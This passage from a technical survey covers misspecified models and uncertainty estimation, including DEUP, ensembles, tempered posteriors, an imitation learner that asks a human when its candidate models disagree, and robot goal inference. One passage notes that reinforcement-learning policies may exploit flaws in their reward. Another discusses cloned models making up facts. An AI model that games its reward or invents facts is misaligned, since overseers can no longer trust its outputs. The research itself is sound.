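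Write $R(f)$ for the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on new examples, $f^*$ for the best possible predictor and $h^*$ for the best one in the learner's class. The excess risk then has two parts:

$$R(f) - R(f^*) \;=\; \underbrace{R(f) - R(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(h^*) - R(f^*)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

The approximation part comes from limited data and limited training. In the coin example it is zero, because 0.8 is as good as anything in the class, so the whole 0.32 bits comes from misspecification. Posterior disagreement measures only how members of the class differ from one another, so it can track the approximation part but misses misspecification. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same systematic error, their disagreement doesn't reveal it.

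Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process fitted to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap between these ranges, its error bands fell far short of covering the true function. After they added five points, the bands shrank to almost nothing everywhere, so a learner that used them to choose its next measurement would have had no reason to measure in the gap.

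They count misspecification as epistemic because a neural network can often reduce it. The functions a network can learn depend on its training procedure as well as its architecture, and new data where its errors are large can help it learn better ones. The coin learner can't reduce its misspecification because its two hypotheses are fixed.

### Predicting the error directly

Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), estimates the excess risk from observed mistakes. After training the main predictor, one runs it on examples it has not seen and records the loss on each. A second model, the error predictor $e(x)$, learns to predict that loss from the input. Subtracting an estimate $a(x)$ of the unavoidable noise gives the epistemic uncertainty:

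$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

For the coin, the error predictor would learn the correct average loss of 1.32 bits, but the noise is harder to estimate. The learner's hypothesis is that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, which implies an entropy, and so a noise level, of 0.72 bits. Subtracting that from the loss gives 0.60 bits instead of 0.32. A misspecified model is therefore a poor source for $a(x)$.

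Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating the noise from repeated measurements of the same input, as biologists do when they replicate an experiment. If two measurements give 3 and 5, the estimated noise variance is 2. When repeated measurements are unavailable, they set $a(x)$ to zero, which makes $u(x)$ an upper bound. The bound can still rank inputs if the noise is about the same across them.

A learner that chooses its own data has no spare examples for measuring errors. DEUP therefore uses each new example twice, first to test the current predictor and then to train the next one. Errors recorded before retraining are soon out of date, so the error predictor also receives information about the current training data, such as how densely the examples lie around an input and how much a set of models disagrees there. In the DEUP experiments, the error predictor could not make reliable estimates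 from the input alone.

They tested DEUP on several tasks:

- **Finding a maximum.** The learner had to find the highest point of the Ackley function, a standard test with many local peaks, in ten dimensions. Starting from 20 points, DEUP reached the global maximum in all three runs, while a search guided by a Gaussian process's own uncertainty got stuck on local peaks.
- **Exploration.** In CartPole, where a program learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, DEUP reduced regret (the reward lost compared with the best play) faster than three other exploration methods over five runs.
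- **Drug combinations.** The task was to predict how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. A deep ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, whereas DEUP's estimates had the right order of magnitude.
- **Unfamiliar images.** A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 also received house numbers from SVHN. The rank correlation between uncertainty and actual error on unfamiliar images was 0.43 for DEUP, 0.38 for a deep ensemble and 0.29 for dropout, which makes a network's predictions vary by switching off random units.

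DEUP did no better than the deep ensemble at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Both scored 0.933, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. DEUP also used another method's variance as one of its inputs, so it corrected a conventional uncertainty estimate rather than replacing it.

DEUP replaces the assumption of a correct model with the assumption that the errors it trains on resemble those the predictor will make in use. To obtain such errors for the image task, Lahlou and colleagues trained on some CIFAR-10 classes and recorded errors on the classes they had left out. If the unfamiliar inputs in use differ from the left-out classes in relevant ways, the error predictor has to extrapolate, and it can be confidently wrong like any other model. Lahlou and colleagues leave a theoretical study of DEUP under misspecification to future work.

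### Can a large enough network avoid the problem?

Enlarging a class of networks reduces the misspecification part of the error, since large networks can represent almost any function. Kato and colleagues argue that it also increases the approximation part, because the best member of the class becomes harder to find. Replacing one class with another that doesn't contain it can even increase misspecification.

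A more basic problem is that making the function flexible doesn't make the rest of the model flexible. The discussion of the classical theorems used two clusters of data at −3 and 3. An infinitely wide network that predicts the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1 can put that centre anywhere, but it still loses 5.5 bits per observation if the inputs don't show which cluster comes next. An ensemble doesn't help either. Kato and colleagues note that its members usually assume the same noise distribution, so their disagreement doesn't include the error this assumption causes.

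Making a network wider can't correct a false assumption of independence either, such as counting a hundred video frames as separate photographs. A missing input causes a subtler problem. Suppose a wide network with a flexible noise distribution predicts house prices from floor area alone. It can learn the exact range of prices for each floor area, so its model is strictly correct, and disagreement among sampled networks rightly vanishes as data accumulate. But that range depends on the mix of neighbourhoods in the training data. In a town with a different mix, the range is wrong, and the sampled networks will still agree on it.

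Flexibility also makes the prior more important. Gelada and Buckman argue in an essay on Bayesian neural networks that a network able to fit any labels needs a prior that favours functions that generalize well, because otherwise the training data can't reduce its uncertainty about new inputs. For example, suppose ten inputs have two possible labels each, and the prior gives equal probability to all 1,024 ways of labelling them. After nine labels are observed, two of these functions remain, and they disagree about the tenth input. With this prior, disagreement about every new input stays at its maximum, however regular the observed labels are. Gelada and Buckman offer only informal arguments that standard priors have this fault, and the good test accuracy of sampled networks shows that those priors do favour functions that generalize to some extent. But *Generalized Variational Inference*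 (2019) notes that wrong information in the prior often outweighs the data when there are few examples relative to the number of weights.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Inconsistency in Bayesian Deep Learning via Generalized Laplace Approximation*, suggest another reason why large networks might escape the problems of misspecification. Bayesian updating in a wrong model is safer if the model class is convex, and they note that the optimization landscape of very large networks is nearly convex. But a convex landscape means that training can move downhill to a good solution without getting trapped, whereas the theory of misspecification requires the average of any two models to be in the class as well. Models with Gaussian noise don't meet that requirement, however easy the networks are to train.

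### The regression problem in neural networks

Researchers later adapted Grünwald and van Ommen's misspecified regression problem to neural networks. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review of the theory, reports that the networks showed a similar inconsistency but became consistent under variational inference. The inconsistent networks used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the method that usually approximates the posterior more closely gave the worse result. This fits the explanation of the original experiments, in which the exact posterior put its weight on bad models whose average predicted well, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, by de Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, shows standard Bayes overfitting in the same way with sums of sines and cosines, so the problem doesn't depend on a particular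 kind of curve.

Here the networks' disagreement overstates their ignorance, the opposite of the error in the coin example, because part of the disagreement only makes up for noise that the likelihood can't represent.

Variational inference may have avoided this because its penalty on distance from the prior prevented overfitting, or because the penalty kept the network from learning much from the data. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* proves that, for certain wide networks, the penalty can be so strong that the predictions approach those of the prior. In the simplest of the original regression experiments, the true function was a flat line at zero, so a network that ignored the data and kept to a prior centred on zero would get that curve right. A more convincing test of variational inference would need a true function far from the prior's average.

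Consistency also doesn't make the remaining uncertainty meaningful. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (2019) shows that as data accumulate, the variational posterior shrinks to a single point, just as the exact posterior does. A consistent learner therefore ends up with the best-fitting model and no disagreement, however far that model is from the truth. The review leaves open whether a network's variational posterior can have the right width as it approaches its limit.

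### Ensembles whose members are ensembles

Averaging can also make disagreement disappear, whether or not the model is wrong. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with several deep ensembles, each with $M$ networks, and treats each ensemble's average prediction as the prediction of a single model. As $M$ grows, each average approaches the mean over all networks that training could produce, so the ensembles agree with one another even if the networks inside them don't.

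The total disagreement among the networks is exactly the sum of the disagreement between ensembles and the disagreement within them. For example, suppose training is equally likely to produce a network that gives the first of two labels a probability of 99% or 1%. The table shows the expected split when each ensemble contains $M$ randomly trained networks.

| Networks per ensemble | Disagreement between ensembles | Disagreement within ensembles | Total |
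|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 bits | 0 | 0.92 bits |
| 2 | 0.46 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 4 | 0.21 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 8 | 0.09 bits | 0.83 bits | 0.92 bits |

Someone who sees only the eight-network averages would conclude that the models nearly agree.

Kirsch confirmed the pattern by training 24 image networks on CIFAR-10 and regrouping them, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about unfamiliar images of house numbers, and their disagreement slowly became less useful for distinguishing those images from CIFAR-10 images. The same collapse occurs with random forests, which average many decision trees, so it isn't limited to neural networks.

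Kirsch then proposes that a single wide network behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. This would explain why disagreement falls as networks get wider. In ten-network ensembles trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, widening the networks lowered disagreement on digits, deliberately ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement still separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who had reported the drop in disagreement earlier, found that similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

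If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract one. Kirsch took a single MNIST network with 64 times the basic width and trained ten masks, each keeping a different part of it. The masks had to differ as much as possible while keeping the training loss low. The ten extracted networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. For large image models, Kirsch removed the final step that averages over regions of a picture and treated the regions as ensemble members. This improved the ranking of easy and difficult images for several ResNets but worsened their calibration, and results for other models were mixed.

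The masks are weaker evidence than they may seem, because their training explicitly rewarded differences and so could have created some of the disagreement instead of uncovering it. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with implicit ensembling but don't prove that it causes the collapse.

In an ensemble of ensembles, averaging hides disagreement among the individual networks, but examining them separately recovers it. With a misspecified model, there may be no such information to recover. If every network assumes the same wrong noise distribution, each still has that assumption when examined separately. Either problem can occur without the other, since a correct model can suffer from the averaging effect and a small ensemble of narrow networks can be misspecified.

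### Methods that don't update like Bayes

The approximation can also distort disagreement. Chen and colleagues compared four versions of the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around the weights found by ordinary training and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. They used the same small network and the same 100 points from a noisy cubic curve, without tempering, and varied only the method of approximating the curvature. The error bands differed visibly, and the most precise version gave the widest ones.

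Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested the approximations more directly. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in two halves, because the posterior after the first half retains all the relevant information from it. On synthetic regression and real image classification, the common methods updated inconsistently and lost information from old data when new data arrived. The methods tested were variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG (which builds a Gaussian from the path of SGD) and a sampler based on Langevin dynamics.

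Pituk and colleagues therefore warn against treating these networks as true Bayesian models, especially in active, continual or transfer learning, where epistemic uncertainty matters most. Active learning collects labels where the networks disagree, on the assumption that a new label will reduce the disagreement without undoing what the networks have already learned.

### Why flattening helps one model and sharpening another

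Chen and colleagues point out an apparent conflict between statisticians, who usually flatten the posterior when they expect their model to be wrong, and deep learning researchers, who usually sharpen it. Both practices can make sense, because flattening suits a model that assumes too little noise and sharpening suits one that assumes too much.

Grünwald and van Ommen's theory provides a condition for safe updating. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the best-fitting parameters and let $\eta = 1/T$ be the power on the likelihood. The condition requires that, for every other $\theta$ in the class,

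$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, \tilde\theta)}\right)^{\eta}\right] \le 1.$$

This limits how often chance can produce strong evidence for a worse model. If the model is correct, the average is exactly 1 at $\eta = 1$. For example, suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it does so 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the rival by 1/4 and each tail multiplies them by 4, so the average is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1$.

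If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 0.8 is still the better hypothesis, but the average rises to $0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.75$. Tails are more common than the 0.8 hypothesis predicts, so they produce misleading evidence too often. Lowering the power to 0.29, a temperature of about 3.4, brings the average back to 1. With a fair coin, no positive power is low enough, because the two hypotheses are equally good.

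Gaussian noise shows how the same condition can permit sharpening. Suppose the model assumes a noise variance of $s^2$ and the true variance is $v$. For a curve at distance $d$ from the true one, the average is

$$\exp\!\left[\frac{\eta d^2}{2s^2}\left(\frac{\eta v}{s^2} - 1\right)\right],$$

which is at most 1 when $T \ge v/s^2$. The lowest safe temperature is therefore the true noise variance divided by the assumed one.

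| Situation | Assumed variance | True variance | Lowest safe temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model expects too much noise | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model is right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy half of the regression data | 1/40 | 1/20 | 2 |

The top row is the earlier Gaussian process example, where $T = 0.1$ gives exactly the correct posterior over curves. A network trained on carefully checked labels is in a similar position. The bottom row is Grünwald and van Ommen's main regression experiment. Half the points are noise-free and lie where every candidate curve passes through zero, so all the information about the curve comes from the other half, whose noise variance is twice what the model assumes. A temperature of 2 corrects for this if the assumed variance stays at 1/40. SafeBayes selected a temperature of about 2.5 in the related polynomial example.

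A standard likelihood can make both errors on the same real dataset. A photograph collection might have thousands of clear images and a few ambiguous ones, in which case the likelihood overestimates the noise in the clear images and underestimates it in the ambiguous ones. The same temperature applies to every image, so the one with the best average score will mostly suit the clear images.

### Better scores with less disagreement

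Suppose the data and the prior together favour network A over network B by 4 to 1. As in the example that introduced temperature, tempering the likelihood at $T = 1/2$ raises these odds to 64 to 1. On familiar inputs, A gives the correct label a probability of 90% and B gives it 60%. On unfamiliar inputs, A gives one label a probability of 99% and B gives it 1%, but the two labels are equally likely. If 5% of the test inputs are unfamiliar, the results are as follows.

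| | $T = 1$ | $T = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, familiar inputs | 0.25 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Log loss, unfamiliar inputs | 1.31 bits | 2.68 bits |
| Log loss, whole test set | 0.30 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Disagreement, familiar inputs | 0.065 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Disagreement, unfamiliar inputs | 0.65 bits | 0.09 bits |

Sharpening improves the overall score because most inputs are familiar and A is better on those. On the unfamiliar inputs, the loss doubles while disagreement falls by a factor of seven. Anyone who chose the temperature by its test score would pick $T = 1/2$ and lose most of the disagreement that warns of unfamiliar inputs.

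Checking whether disagreement still ranks inputs correctly wouldn't reveal this loss. At both temperatures, unfamiliar inputs have at least about ten times as much disagreement as familiar ones, so a detector that only compares inputs works equally well. Kirsch's MNIST networks similarly had less disagreement but slightly better detection of unfamiliar images. The loss matters when a system acts on the amount of disagreement, for example by sending every input above 0.5 bits to a person. At $T = 1/2$, none of the unfamiliar inputs in the example would be sent.

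Chen and colleagues' results with real networks support the same conclusion. In their method, the power on the likelihood changes the width of the Gaussian around the trained weights but not its centre. A well-chosen power improved predictions on data like the training set, but the best value depended strongly on how they approximated the curvature. The method remained vulnerable when test data came from a different domain.

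## 2020 to 2026: imitators that grow certain about people they cannot represent

A learner that imitates a person can use disagreement among its models to decide when to ask that person for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed such a learner and proved that it asks less and less often and rarely takes actions that its teacher would be extremely unlikely to take. The proofs assume that one of the learner's models describes the teacher exactly. If none does, the models can converge on a wrong description, and the learner then stops asking the questions that might have exposed the mistake.

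Cohen and colleagues call the person the demonstrator and the learner the imitator. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, based on everything that has happened so far. Earlier theory assumed the imitator could start over many times. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for a single run without resets, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

### When the imitator acts and when it asks

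The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, each with a positive prior weight $w(\pi)$. At every step it does the following:

1. It computes the posterior weight of each candidate, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose:
$$w(\pi \mid h) \;\propto\; w(\pi) \prod_{k:\ \text{demonstrator chose } a_k} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}).$$
2. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. These candidates form the top set. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of them.
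3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the top set has two candidates. One gives left a probability of 70% and right 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The imitator goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. If the candidates agreed completely, it would never ask.

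Cohen and colleagues tried this on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each candidate policy assigns a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 to a "yes" for each pair of client and question, so there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ candidates. A client quits once the evidence is 100 to 1 that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities.

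With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked about 487 times per run, averaged over 20 runs of 32,768 steps. About 12,300 steps per run called for a recommendation, so the imitator handled roughly 96% of them alone, and no client quit. After 1,000 steps of one run, the credible candidates assigned probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of answers. The imitator used the lowest, 0.11, and left the remaining probability to its other options, including asking.

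### What the theorems guarantee

Write $\pi^d$ for the demonstrator's policy, $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of actions and $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$. The first theorem limits the asking:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \;\le\; s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right).$$

Because the sum of cubes is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but the number of questions can still be infinite. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ is compatible with the theorem and gives about 2,000 questions in a million steps.

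By the second theorem, the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$. When the demonstrator follows $\pi^d$, the odds of any rival against $\pi^d$ do not rise on average, so neither does the inverse posterior weight, $1/w(\pi^d \mid h)$. The chance that this inverse ever rises from $1/w(\pi^d)$ to $1/\alpha$ is therefore at most $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$. In the travel agency with equal priors, this bound is about five in a billion.

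As long as the true policy is in the top set, the minimum in step 3 can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability for an action. So if the demonstrator would never do something, the imitator never does it either. For an event that the demonstrator would cause within $t$ steps with probability $p$, the probability that the imitator causes it while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

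$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\log\log\Big(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^{3}}.$$

This theorem also requires that the environment and the demonstrator don't react to who chose an action. The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly. For the travel agency, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, and the bound falls below 1 only if $p$ is smaller than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. The theorem proves that a guarantee exists but doesn't give a usable number. The toy run shows that actual behaviour can be far better than the bounds.

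All of these results depend on the prior weight of the true policy. If $w(\pi^d) = 0$, the limit on asking becomes infinite, the guaranteed chance of keeping the true policy disappears, and the last bound, which depends on $s$, becomes meaningless. Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume realizability, meaning that $\pi^d \in \Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the list of candidate policies. They acknowledge that this is infeasible in many realistic settings, because a computational model of a demonstrator will always differ from the real one.

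### A demonstrator who looks at the calendar

The following illustration uses the three probabilities from the travel agency example and is not a published result. Each day a demonstrator chooses between two actions, always A on weekdays and always B at weekends. The imitator gives equal prior weight to three candidates, which choose A with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No candidate takes the day of the week into account.

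The first weekend answer eliminates the candidate that always chooses A. After that, every A doubles the odds of the 2/3 candidate over the 1/3 candidate, and every B halves them. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the 1/3 candidate leaves the top set once the A answers outnumber the B answers by 47, since $2^{47}$ is just over $10^{14}$. Seven answers typically contain five As and two Bs, so this takes about 110 answers. The imitator asks on a third of the days in this period, so the period lasts about eleven months.

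| Top set | Chooses A | Chooses B | Asks | Wrong on a weekday | Wrong at the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 2/3 and 1 (before the first weekend answer) | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 (the next eleven months) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 only (from then on) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The imitator makes mistakes even while it is still asking, because all its candidates assign some probability to B on weekdays. Once it stops asking, its error rate rises from 33% to 43%. It then chooses A on two-thirds of weekend days, though the demonstrator never chooses A on weekends. Only the demonstrator's choices update the posterior, so it stays fixed after the last question.

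This is the collapse onto the best-fitting model described by the classical theorems, except that here it also stops new data from arriving. A smaller $\alpha$ only delays the collapse. With $\alpha = 10^{-28}$, the imitator reaches the same result after about 219 answers instead of 110.

Forcing the imitator to keep asking, say on one day in twenty, would not make it less certain either. The answers would still favour 2/3 over 1/3 by an average of three bits for every seven answers. But they would let someone compare the imitator's predictions with the demonstrator's choices. The overall rates would look reassuringly close, since the imitator chooses A on 67% of days and the demonstrator on 71%. The mistake shows up only when weekdays and weekends are compared separately. An error predictor like the one in DEUP could learn this difference if it received the date, because the imitator's log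 loss is 0.58 bits on weekdays and 1.58 bits at weekends.

If we add a fourth candidate that follows the weekday rule, it predicts every answer with certainty, so its share of the posterior never falls. While this candidate is in the top set, the imitator never chooses B on a weekday or A at the weekend, and the other candidates drop out after about 50 answers. In this example, even a prior weight of one in a million would be enough to make the imitator always right, but with no prior weight on the fourth candidate, the imitator would be permanently wrong.

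One response is to make the list of candidates enormous. Cohen and colleagues suggest all programs that run in linear time, with prior weights that halve for each additional bit of length. This list contains the weekday rule if the history the programs receive includes the date. But the bounds are then even weaker. If the demonstrator's policy needs a 1,000-bit program, its prior weight is roughly $2^{-1000}$. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than that weight, the bound on asking exceeds $10^{1200}$. Cohen and colleagues point out that asking constantly at first could quickly raise the weight of the true policy if many candidates make clearly different predictions.

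### When one candidate is nearly right

No list of candidate models contains a perfect model of a person, but one candidate might come close. Cohen and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, called approximate realizability. They only conjecture that if the candidate that best approximates the demonstrator rarely causes certain bad events, then plausibly the imitator will rarely cause them too.

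The weekday example doesn't contradict this, because its best approximation already chooses A on most weekend days. But the word "best" raises a difficulty if the demonstrator instead chooses A every day except for a random one day in a thousand. The candidate that always chooses A would then be almost perfect.

About 92% of the time, the first 80 answers contain no exception and the other two candidates drop out. The imitator then always chooses A and is wrong once in a thousand days. In the other 8% of cases, an exception arrives while the imitator is still asking. The nearly perfect candidate assigned that exception a probability of zero, so the candidate's posterior weight becomes zero. The imitator eventually settles on 2/3 and chooses B on a third of all days. This example, too, is only an illustration.

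By Kullback-Leibler divergence, the candidate that always chooses A is infinitely far from this demonstrator, because it rules out something that happens. By that measure 2/3 is the best approximation, although it behaves much worse. The squared Hellinger distance,

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_a \big(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2,$$

gives the more sensible ranking, 0.001 for the candidate that always chooses A and 0.33 for 2/3. The conjecture would thus need a measure of closeness under which good behaviour counts, together with a reason why the posterior should favour the candidate that is closest by that measure. Bayes' rule provides such a reason only for Kullback-Leibler divergence, and even then the best-fitting model can temporarily lose to worse ones.

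In this case, a small change to the candidate solves the problem. If it assigned B a probability of one in a million instead of zero, it would lose about 18 bits relative to the 2/3 candidate at an exception and regain them over about 31 ordinary answers. The same change would not help with the weekday demonstrator.

The second theorem's argument also fails for a best approximation, because it requires that a rival's odds not rise on average, and this is guaranteed only for the true policy. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the odds of the worse hypothesis rose by a factor of 1.75 per toss on average.

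A proof for approximate realizability might contain an explicit error term, like the one in Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*. Their learner sees what happens when an expert acts but doesn't see the actions. It learns a separate policy for each of $H$ steps, trying to make the next observation look like the expert's. A class of test functions judges how well it succeeds. Up to constant factors, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

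$$H^2\,\epsilon_{\text{be}} + H^2\,\epsilon.$$

More data reduces $\epsilon$ but not $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$, which measures the limits of the test functions. With 50 steps and an $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$ of 0.0001, the term that more data does not reduce is 0.25, on a scale where the worst possible cost is 1.

However, this term doesn't account for a demonstrator whose policy is missing from the learner's class. Sun and colleagues assume that the class contains the expert's policy, and use that assumption to link one step to the next. Their single-step result is closer to what Cohen and colleagues would need, because it compares the learned policy with the best one in the class. But their theorem for the whole sequence doesn't extend this comparison to classes that lack the expert's policy.

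### Errors that grow with the length of the sequence

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) offer the closest thing to a theory of imitation with a misspecified model in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They study behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded demonstrations by maximizing the probability it assigns to the demonstrator's actions. Training a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) is a special case where each token is an action.

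If the class contains the expert's policy, the length of the sequence doesn't matter. For a finite class of $|\Pi|$ policies and $n$ demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned and the expert's distribution over whole sequences is at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take a million policies, 100,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$. The distance is then at most 0.019, so any quality score between 0 and 1 drops by at most 0.019 on average, whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand.

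Behaviour cloning can fail badly when the policy class doesn't contain the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues construct problems in which some policy in the class has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert. Behaviour cloning, which maximizes the log-likelihood, instead chooses a policy whose squared distance is at least proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a ceiling. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and $H = 500$ tokens, this lower bound is already 0.5 times a constant.

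They then ask how many times larger the learned policy's squared distance must be than that of the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data.

| Method | Factor | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token prediction | At least proportional to $H$, infinite in the worst case | |
| Robust next-token prediction | About $H$ | Needs the expert's probability for each action |
| $\rho$-estimator | A constant | Requires an impractical min-max optimization |
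| Special method for two possible tokens | At most $H/K$, rounded up | Needs more computation as $K$ grows |

No objective that sums a separate loss for each token can avoid a factor proportional to $H$, even in methods that consult the expert during training. The $\rho$-estimator shows that the demonstrations contain enough information to do better, but extracting it is hard. For a simplified language model with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant or a power of $\log H$, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their result does not rule out intermediate factors such as $\sqrt{H}$.

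Near-realizability is enough to keep the error of ordinary next-token prediction from growing with length if some policy in the class is close to the expert in chi-squared divergence. This requirement is strict, because the chi-squared divergence can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is small.

These theorems concern a single fitted policy, not a posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities that a policy gives to the demonstrations, and next-token prediction adds up the logarithms of those same probabilities, so with many demonstrations the two tend to favour the same policies. A Bayesian imitator should therefore have the same problem, although Rohatgi and colleagues don't analyse the rule for asking. The lower bounds also apply to specially constructed problems, and errors on a typical task may grow more slowly or not at all.

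### Guessing what the demonstrator knew

An imitator may be unable to reproduce a demonstrator's policy because it lacks some of the information she uses. The forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, which discusses GPT-3, argues that a cloned policy then acts with the demonstrator's confidence instead of its own. To match her choices as well as possible, it has to average over the facts it can't see, which is equivalent to guessing those facts and then acting as if it had observed them.

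The weekday imitator behaves this way. It chooses A two-thirds of the time, which is the same as guessing "weekday" each morning with probability 2/3 and then following the rule with complete confidence. The demonstrator never shows doubt about what day it is, so the imitator has no example of how to behave when in doubt.

The same argument applies to asking questions, if the policy copies that action too. A person who knows a subject well rarely looks things up, so a clone that knows less also rarely looks things up and makes up what it doesn't know. Conversely, a clone that knows more than the person may ask for information it doesn't need. According to the post, this mismatch can occur even when both have the same information. For example, a policy that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely.

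The post attributes some of GPT-3's invented facts to this mechanism but reports no measurements. It suggests correcting the problem with further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for results and so penalizes overconfidence. However, the policy may then exploit flaws in the reward.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids part of the problem because its rate of asking depends on disagreement among its candidates, not on how often the demonstrator asks. This helps only while the candidates disagree, and candidates that all lack the same piece of information can average over it in the same way.

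### A robot that can reject every hypothesis

Learners that try to infer what a person wants, instead of copying the person's actions, face the same difficulty if the true goal is missing from their hypotheses. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gave a robot a way to detect this. The robot estimates which goal best explains the person's behavior and also how well any of the goals explains it.

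Each hypothesis $\theta$ gives weights to a few features of a movement, such as the distance from the table, and these determine a cost $C_\theta$. The robot assumes that a person chooses a trajectory $x$ with probability

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$, the person moves at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always chooses the optimal path. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$. If every hypothesis fits best with a low $\beta$, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and keep its prior.

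The fair coin shows how this prevents false certainty. One hypothesis is that a person prefers heads, and the other is that she prefers tails. Each assigns a cost of 0 to the preferred side and 1 to the other. If $\beta$ is fixed at $\ln 4$, about 1.39, the hypotheses predict heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, and the same false certainty results. If the learner can adjust $\beta$, tosses of a fair coin push it towards zero, where both hypotheses predict 50% heads and the tosses no longer favour either.

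Some errors in the model of a person are harmless. In the formula, doubling all the cost weights and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability the same, so if the weights can take any size, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred costs and doesn't change which movements the robot prefers. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights to give $\beta$ a meaning of its own.

In the first experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses covered the efficiency of the movement and the distances from the table and from a laptop.

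- When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the correct goal.
- When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's features, confidence was low for every hypothesis.
- From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. For one such path, the robot became highly confident that the laptop was what mattered.
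- When they tried to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the model expected them to lower it at once. A single demonstration gave an unclear answer, but all 12 together pointed to the right goal.

The third result matters most here because it shows that a missing goal goes unnoticed if a known feature happens to explain the same behaviour. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again, because in some of them the demonstrator ignored the laptop.

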